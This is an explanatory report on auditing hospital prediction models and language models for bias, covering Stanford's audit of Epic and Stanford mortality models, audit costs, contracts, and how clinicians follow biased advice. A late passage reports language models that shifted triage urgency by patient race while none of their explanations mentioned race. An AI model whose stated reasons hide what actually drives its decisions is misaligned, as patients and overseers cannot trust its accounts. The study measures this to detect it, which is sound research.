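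Lu and colleagues tested two models. One, from Epic, the largest American supplier of health-record software, is a logistic regression with 46 inputs. The other, built by Stanford, is a gradient-boosting model with 13,189 inputs that scores only patients in hospital. They tested Epic's model in primary care, and both models on the cancer wards and in general hospital medicine, where staff were already using Stanford's.

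To avoid waiting a year or more to see who died, the team asked doctors the "surprise question": would you be surprised if this patient died within one year (two years in primary care)? If the doctor answered no, the team counted the patient as someone the model should flag. In primary care, 70 of the 79 doctors approached replied, as did 18 of 22 in hospital medicine. Two oncologists answered for their own patients on the cancer wards.

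| Setting and model | Patients or hospital stays | Flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Actual / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 338 | 9% | 37% | 83% | 4.1 |
| Cancer wards, Epic | 150 | 21% | 27% | 88% | 3.0 |
| Cancer wards, Stanford | 114 | 75% | 89% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Hospital medicine, Epic | 305 | 11% | 20% | 76% | 2.5 |
| Hospital medicine, Stanford | 225 | 38% | 69% | 80% | 1.5 |

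The last column divides the number of patients whose death would not have surprised their doctor by the number of deaths the model predicted. Both models seem to underestimate risk badly by this measure, but doctors can expect more deaths than occur. For 44% of patients in hospital medicine, death would not have surprised the doctor. In an earlier group of 5,965 patients on whom Stanford had tested its model, 24% died within a year. In the audit, Epic's model predicted that about 17% would die and Stanford's predicted about 29%. The errors might therefore be much smaller when measured against real deaths, and Stanford's model might overestimate risk.

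The comparison also favoured Stanford's model. Doctors could see its flag when they answered, and one of the oncologists sometimes consulted it. The team matched the Stanford model's scores to the day of each answer, but could not retrieve Epic's past daily scores and used a single extract instead. For the cancer wards, that extract was two to nine months older than the doctors' answers, and a cancer patient's condition can change a lot in that time.

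Neither model performed differently in men and women. The clearest gap between groups was on the cancer wards, among Hispanic patients whose race was recorded as "other". Of the patients the oncologists considered at risk, Epic's model flagged 2 of 22 in this group (9%), compared with 28 of 105 overall (27%). It flagged two of the nine women and none of the 13 men, so a check by sex or ethnicity alone would have missed how badly it did for these men. The oncologists had judged about the same share of this group to be at risk as of all patients, so Lu and colleagues thought it more likely that the model underestimated the group's risk than that the doctors overestimated it, but they could not be sure.

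Thirteen is a very small sample, and some patients may be counted more than once because they returned to hospital. The team estimated uncertainty by resampling the data, which gave an interval of 0% to 0% for the men and wrongly implied that the result was certain. An exact method gives 0% to about 25%. Lu and colleagues recommend exact methods for small groups in future, and they treated most of the other gaps they found as inconclusive because they were based on fewer than ten patients.

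The doctors' answers may differ between patient groups. In hospital medicine, doctors considered 18% of Hispanic patients of "other" race to be at risk, compared with 68% of Asian patients. Differences in age or illness could explain this. If the doctors instead judged similar patients differently, the audit measured the models against a biased label.

The work took an average of 115 person-hours per setting, spread over eight to ten months:

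| Task | Average hours |
|---|---|
| Processing and analysing data | 48 |
| Asking doctors for answers | 24 |
| Organising gifts of chocolate for doctors who were asked | 24 |
| Working out the sample size | 15 |
| Surveying the clinicians who would decide | 8 |

Getting ethical approval to link patients with doctors in primary care took another nine hours. The doctors took about seven hours to answer. The team spent about 40 of the 115 hours writing and revising code and slides, so they thought a repeat would take 75 hours and could be finished in a few weeks.

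Another hospital would probably need more than 115 hours, because Stanford already had a research database in a standard format, daily lists of patients, and staff who could extract Epic's scores. The team had also chosen its sample size to measure calibration in all patients together. This required 176 patients in primary care, 66 in hospital medicine and only 19 on the cancer wards, far too few to compare ethnic groups. The 115 hours therefore produced an overall check and some possible differences between groups to investigate, but a conclusive comparison would have needed many more patients.

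Missing data caused much of the difficulty. When the team linked the doctors' answers to the models' scores and patients' details, they lost about a quarter of the answers for Epic's model and 45% of those for Stanford's in the two hospital settings. If the excluded patients differed from the rest, the results could be wrong. Earlier work at a Stanford clinic had found that the race in patients' records often differed from the race they reported. Eight of the ten clinicians surveyed named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits, and five named lack of access to data.

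All ten clinicians said that a model's results by patient group would affect whether they used it, but they were also co-authors of the study, so other clinicians might be less interested. Lu and colleagues recommend requiring an audit before launch and paying for it from the budget of the care programme that will use the model. They acknowledge that a hospital's own auditors have limited independence.

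A surgical audit could avoid the surprise question, because most outcomes that surgical models predict are known within 30 days. The hours spent collecting doctors' answers could go to reviewing records to confirm who had a complication. The University of California, Davis took a similar approach with its model that predicts the risk of an emergency visit or unplanned admission and helps staff choose patients for extra support. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how the team compared predictions with a year of recorded visits and admissions by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood. This method doesn't rely on doctors' guesses, but patients who have trouble reaching a hospital will still look healthier than they are.

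### Checks before buying

A hospital has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 80% had models from the company that supplied their health-record software, and about half had models from other companies. Many therefore depend on a supplier for the data an audit needs, as Stanford depended on Epic for past scores.

*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, November 2026) proposes that hospital leaders set up oversight before they deploy a tool, demand transparency from suppliers, build equity into clinical work and make disparities visible. It assigns particular decisions to particular leaders, which addresses a weakness in the Joint Commission's guidance. It includes a checklist for auditing a tool's fairness before purchase, sample contract clauses and criteria for deciding whether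 a model should keep race or ancestry as an input. It also proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and for safety-net systems, which treat many poor and uninsured patients.

These are proposals, which Runquist presents as a way to put existing frameworks into practice. The evidence behind them mostly concerns bias against Black patients, so a hospital that adopted them would still need to consider sex, age, language and disability.

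Contracts matter more now because federal rules will soon stop requiring suppliers of certified health-record software to provide model cards. The Stanford audit suggests that a hospital should ask the supplier to store every score with its date and let the hospital export them, so that auditors can test past predictions. The supplier should also provide results for each group, with the number of patients and events, and give notice of updates. The hospital should be able to switch the model off without a penalty if a check fails. Small hospitals, which have less bargaining power, could buy jointly with others.

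### Are audits beyond small hospitals?

Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Palmieri and colleagues argue that many of them may lack the expertise and budget for an independent bias audit. Even at Stanford's lower figure of 75 hours per model, auditing 20 models would take 1,500 hours, or most of one person's working year. If a strict rule led small hospitals to give up useful models, their patients would lose the benefits. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that for rural and independent hospitals serving vulnerable patients, lagging in technology can lead to gaps in care.

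More money would not fully solve the problem, because small hospitals have too few patients. A hospital with 10,000 operations a year would need about 25 years to measure the pneumonia model's sensitivity precisely in a small minority group, and one with 1,000 would need about 250 years.

Palmieri and colleagues suggest doing much of the checking once for all hospitals. Hospitals rely on state licensing to establish that a doctor is competent, but no comparable agency exists for AI. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories that would test models on hospitals' behalf. The Biden administration supported the approach, but the Trump administration opposes it, and critics fear that CHAI, which has many industry members, could entrench the largest suppliers and act as an unofficial regulator. In June 2026, federal health officials said the sector wanted help with governance and with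 evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

Shared testing also has a scientific limit, because a model that works in one hospital can fail in another. When researchers outside Epic tested the company's sepsis detection model, its AUROC was 0.63, far below the advertised figure. Nigam Shah, one of the Stanford auditors, therefore wants hospitals to share methods instead of relying on a single evaluation. In an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, he argues that hospitals should insist on procedures and software for training and evaluating models on their own patients. These tools would save much of the time Stanford spent writing code, but they would not give a small hospital more patients to test models on.

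Shared testing and local trials work better together. A shared laboratory or a group of hospitals could measure a model's sensitivity and calibration in each patient group, with enough patients to give a clear answer, and should include small and rural hospitals. Each hospital would then need only a silent trial on its own patients before launch. The supplier should pay for much of the shared test, since it profits from every sale, but someone else should choose the patients and publish the results.

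Hospitals can also match the effort to the risk, as the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend for monitoring. Lighter requirements for smaller hospitals are harder to defend, because a missed complication does the same harm in a hospital with 40 beds as in one with 800. A small hospital can reasonably do less of the testing itself, but it should want the same evidence before using the same model for the same decision.

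## Does passing an audit mean that patients will be treated fairly?

A prediction helps or harms a patient through what surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses do after reading it, and a subgroup evaluation does not cover those actions. Two hospitals could use the same accurate model and treat the same patient very differently.

### One score, three decisions

Suppose a calculator correctly estimates that a woman with bowel cancer has a 12% risk of dying within 30 days of surgery. One hospital reserves monitored beds for patients with a risk above 10%, so she gets one. At a second hospital, the surgeon turns away all patients with a risk above 10%, including her. At a third, the surgeon tells her the figure and lets her decide whether to have the operation.

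Refusal is the hardest of these uses to defend, because the score leaves out the risk of not operating. *Should We Rely on AI to Help Avoid Bias in Patient Selection* (Binkley, Kemp and Scully, 2022) points out that surgery is the only chance of long-term survival for many cancers and heart diseases. A 10% cut-off would rule out a patient with a 12% risk of dying from an operation and a 70% risk of dying from the disease without it. It would accept a patient for whom the figures are 3% and 5%, even though the first patient has far more to gain from surgery.

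When the surgeon leaves the decision to the patient, the way the surgeon words the risk can affect the choice. The surgeon can say that 12 in 100 patients like her die, or that 88 in 100 survive. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, cite research in which doctors were more likely to choose surgery when they saw survival rates rather than death rates. Patients may react similarly. If surgeons tended to quote survival to one group and death to another, the two groups could have surgery at different rates despite identical risk scores. A hospital can check for such differences by comparing how many patients in each group, at the same predicted risk, were offered surgery and how many accepted.

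The same error in the score can also help a patient in one use and harm her in another. In the table, the assumed cut-off is 10% for both the monitored bed and the operation.

| | Monitored bed | Offer of surgery | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk 12%, true risk 6% | She gets a bed she may not need | The surgeon refuses an operation she could probably tolerate | She may turn down an operation that would have helped |
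| Predicted risk 6%, true risk 12% | She goes to an ordinary ward, where staff may notice a problem late | She gets an operation that the cut-off should have ruled out, which may still be her best option | She agrees, believing the risk is half what it is |

A hospital that audited the model for use in assigning beds might reasonably accept that it overestimates risk in one group, since the worst result would be some unnecessary monitoring. If surgeons later used the same score to select patients for surgery, they would deny some patients in that group an operation because of the overestimate.

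GMJ News' *Algorithmic bias in health care extends far beyond fairness metrics* (2026) reports that an editorial in *The Lancet Digital Health* also considers technical fairness metrics insufficient and calls on hospitals to address biased training data and the settings in which staff use a model. Access to the model is part of that setting. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review, notes that a model can perform equally well in every group and still widen inequality if only well-resourced academic centres have it. Comparing error rates within those centres would not reveal this inequality.

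### How clinicians act on biased advice

Hospitals expect clinicians to catch a model's mistakes. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe an experiment on this, published in 2023 by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

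Participants first judged two cases unaided and were right 73% of the time. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

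| Advice | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The biased models did about four times as much damage as the ordinary model did good. Heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but most of the damage remained, and the two points that the maps seemed to recover could be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, in which explanations also added little to good advice. The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the further gain was not statistically significant.

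American device law exempts some software partly on the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will not rely on it too much. These experiments are only indirect evidence against that assumption, because software that analyses X-rays is not exempt and a list of risk factors is easier to check than a heat map.

The wording of the advice seems to matter more. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each summary described a man in a mental-health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought he might turn violent. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random, so the same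 story could be about a white man for one participant and an African-American man for another.

Some participants got no advice. Others got advice from a language model that the researchers had either left unbiased or trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation to call the police or a flag for risk of violence. The table gives clinicians' odds of calling the police for African-American and Muslim men, relative to their odds in otherwise similar calls about white men or men whose religion the summary did not mention, with 95% confidence intervals.

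| | African-American men | Muslim men |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.84 (0.60 to 1.17) | 0.85 (0.60 to 1.20) |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 (1.06 to 2.25) | 1.49 (1.01 to 2.21) |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76 to 1.65) | 0.79 (0.53 to 1.18) |

Clinicians who showed no bias on their own became biased when they were given the model's recommendations. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their unbiased judgement, but for race, the intervals for recommendations and flags overlap so much that the difference between their effects is uncertain. There is stronger evidence that clinicians followed recommendations more than flags. A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled their odds of doing so (2.82), while a biased flag had no clear effect (0.87), and those intervals do not overlap.

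Unbiased advice also had less effect as a flag than as a recommendation. An unbiased recommendation raised clinicians' odds of calling the police by a factor of 2.74, and an unbiased flag raised them by a factor of 1.57. A surgical risk score is like a flag, because it gives a probability without recommending an action. A hospital that adds a rule, such as "above 10%, do not operate", makes the score more like a recommendation.

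Warning people about an AI's errors helps a little. In three experiments, Vicente and Matute had people classify images of tissue as showing or not showing an invented disease, with advice from a biased AI. In the first, 175 university students were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. Those told how often it was wrong followed fewer of its wrong suggestions. A general warning about errors and bias also worked in the second experiment. But in the third, people who got the warning and the AI's help still made more mistakes than people who worked alone.

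The participants then classified more images without the AI, and those who had not seen a warning were more likely to keep repeating its bias. If clinicians learn from a model in the same way, switching off a biased model would not immediately undo its effects. The task was artificial, and experienced surgeons might be less impressionable than students. However, Vicente and Matute also cite a case study of clinicians whose decisions shifted unintentionally after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

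Knowing that a model has passed an audit could make clinicians less watchful. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. It suggests that participants probably assumed someone had already validated the system. A hospital that announces that a model has passed a fairness check should therefore also tell staff for which groups the result was inconclusive.

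Good advice may not remove an existing difference between groups. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both following the same script. The physicians answered four questions about care and could then revise their answers with help from GPT-4, an older language model from OpenAI.

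Physicians' average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, so the gap stayed at about 15 points. Goh and colleagues could not explain why physicians did better for the Black woman, the opposite of what an earlier study with the same videos had found. They suggest that the physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching. The trial covered only one case. Because every physician got the advice, part of the gain may have come from a second look at the questions.

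### The comparison with unaided judgement

A hospital that rejects a flawed model leaves the decision to surgeons, whose judgement can also be unfair. Binkley and colleagues argue that some surgeons overestimate the risk of operating on Black and poor patients, who then miss surgery that could save their lives. They cite studies in which doctors judged similar illnesses to be more severe in Black patients and offered them aggressive treatment less often.

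Much of this happens in what surgeons call the "eyeball test", a quick impression of how frail someone is. Binkley and colleagues compare a White woman and a Black woman with equally severe lung disease. The Black woman may look sicker because she took public transport and walked several blocks to the surgeon's office, while the White woman came by car. Surgeons also have a personal reason to avoid risk, because hospitals publish or track how many of each surgeon's patients die, but nobody holds surgeons to account for refusing to operate.

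Binkley and colleagues see three advantages in using a model. It would estimate risk from the medical record instead of the patient's appearance, it would have no reputation to protect, and it could keep a log of patients whom surgeons turned down. The log may be the most valuable, because surgical registries leave those patients out. A hospital could also start such a log without buying a model.

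The other two advantages are less secure. Medical records contain clinicians' impressions too, so a model that uses a doctor's grading of frailty will reproduce any bias in it. A surgeon worried about death rates can also still refuse a patient, and can cite the model's risk estimate as the reason. Binkley and colleagues accept that a model could perpetuate bias if its developers attributed every death to the patient's own illness. They want developers to account for the experience of the surgeon and the hospital, and to treat higher death rates in Black patients as partly the result of unequal care. Their essay argues for such models but does not test one.

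Unaided judgement is also not always biased in the way they describe. In Adam and colleagues' experiment, clinicians who received no advice did not treat African-American men worse, and in Goh and colleagues' trial, physicians initially did better for the Black patient. Neither experiment involved surgeons choosing whom to operate on, and stating a man's race in writing may not trigger the prejudices that his appearance or voice would. A hospital therefore has to measure bias in its own clinicians' unaided decisions before it can say whether a model reduces it.

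Suppose that each year 100 women and 100 men at a hospital will have a complication, and that staff without a model arrange extra monitoring for 40 of the women and 50 of the men. With one model, they monitor 55 women and 80 men. The gap between women and men grows from 10 percentage points to 25, but 15 more women get the care they need. With a second model, they monitor 35 women and 85 men. A hospital could defend using the first model, but it should reject the second because women would be worse off than with no model, even though the total monitored would rise from 90 to 120.

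To justify using a model with a known gap, a hospital would have to show that:

- clinicians using the model make better decisions in the worse-served group than clinicians without it, after counting needless treatment as well as missed complications;
- this holds for patients and staff like its own, since the model's accuracy alone does not establish what clinicians will do with it;
- the worse-served group does not lose places to other patients when beds or operations are scarce;
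- no affordable remedy, such as a better outcome label or an extra blood test, would narrow the gap.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues' subgroup net benefit could serve for the first of these, if the hospital measured its current practice in the same way. A randomised trial would give the best evidence, but it would need very many patients to measure the effect in a small minority. A cheaper first step is to have surgeons record their own estimate and intended decision before they see the score. The hospital can then compare the surgeons' estimates and the scores with outcomes in each group, and see for which patients the score changed the decision. It would also need to follow up the patients who did not have surgery.

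The main reply to this argument is that a shared model spreads one error widely. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2025) warn that AI could perpetuate health inequalities at scale. In surgery, a shared model would make a second opinion less of a safeguard. If each surgeon wrongly refuses one suitable patient in five, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that two surgeons both refuse a suitable patient is one in 25. If both follow the same model and cut-off, and the model errs as often as each surgeon did, the chance is one in five. In reality, surgeons share some prejudices, so the difference would be smaller.

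A shared error is easier to correct, though. Changing the outcome label removed most of the bias that Obermeyer's team found in the cost-based algorithm, and no one can retrain thousands of surgeons so quickly. That advantage depends on someone looking for the error and on surgeons being free to depart from the score until it is corrected.

### When only the patient's description changes

Clinicians also ask language models for advice, and these models process everything in a patient's notes, including mentions of race, sex or housing. Evidence on whether such mentions bias the advice is mixed. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* covers 11 studies of racial bias. In one, GPT-4 recommended advanced scans less often for patients from underrepresented groups, but in another its diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between groups.

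Equal accuracy across patient groups does not guarantee equal treatment. A more direct test is to change only the description of the patient and see whether the model's advice changes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) did this in *Disparity Laundering* with 120 real cases from emergency care. They gave five language models, including Meta's Llama and Google's MedGemma, versions of each case that were identical except for the patient's stated race. The models' decisions included rating the urgency of each case from 1 to 5.

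Changing the patient's race from White to Black altered the urgency in 6% to 11% of answers, depending on the model. Some answers would have changed anyway because language models vary their answers at random, but random changes would raise and lower the urgency equally often. In 462 of the 574 changed answers, the urgency was higher for the Black patient.

An ordinary subgroup evaluation would have missed this. When the researchers compared the models' answers with the urgency recorded for 60 of the patients, the average error differed by at most 0.034 of a level between the Black and White versions. A model can have the same average error in both groups even if it errs towards more urgent care in one and less urgent care in the other.

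The researchers also built teams in which five copies of a model answered separately, discussed the case and made a joint decision. They tried four ways of organising the discussion with each of the five models. In all 20 combinations, the teams on average still gave the Black version more urgent care, by 0.02 to 0.07 of an urgency level. Telling the model to be fair at the final step, or hiding words about race from it at that step, barely helped, because race had already affected the urgency levels that earlier steps passed on. Asking every copy to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations.

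Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem either. In a further run, two of the models explained their answers. The team's decision differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those pairs mentioned race.

The simplest remedy was to remove race from the notes before any copy processed them. This eliminated the gap by design and barely changed accuracy. But it would leave clues such as neighbourhood or language, and would lose useful information where race improves a prediction, as it did for cancer recurrence.

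Wang and colleagues argue that giving Black patients more urgent care can do harm, even if it may seem to correct for past neglect, because it takes scarce staff and beds from other patients and can lead to unnecessary tests and admissions. Their argument is strongest if the recorded urgency levels were right. If emergency staff had underestimated how ill Black patients were, some of the apparent overtreatment would be appropriate.

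These percentages do not apply to surgery, where the decisions are different, and the five models did not include the strongest commercial ones. But a hospital could use the same method before letting surgeons consult a language model. It could take 200 old preoperative notes, change the stated race, sex, first language or housing one at a time, and compare the model's advice on whether to operate. Running each unchanged note through the model several times would show how much the answers vary by chance.

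Changing the patient's description in a note cannot reveal errors that come from the records themselves, because both versions contain the same oxygen readings and the same missing diagnoses. A subgroup evaluation can reveal such errors. A change in the advice is also not always a fault. A woman has a higher risk of nausea after an anaesthetic than an otherwise identical man, so advice about preventing it should differ. But if a model advises against a hip replacement once the notes say that the patient lives in a hostel, the surgeon should ask whether living there makes the operation more dangerous or only makes recovery harder to arrange. A hospital can often solve the second problem by finding the patient somewhere to stay.
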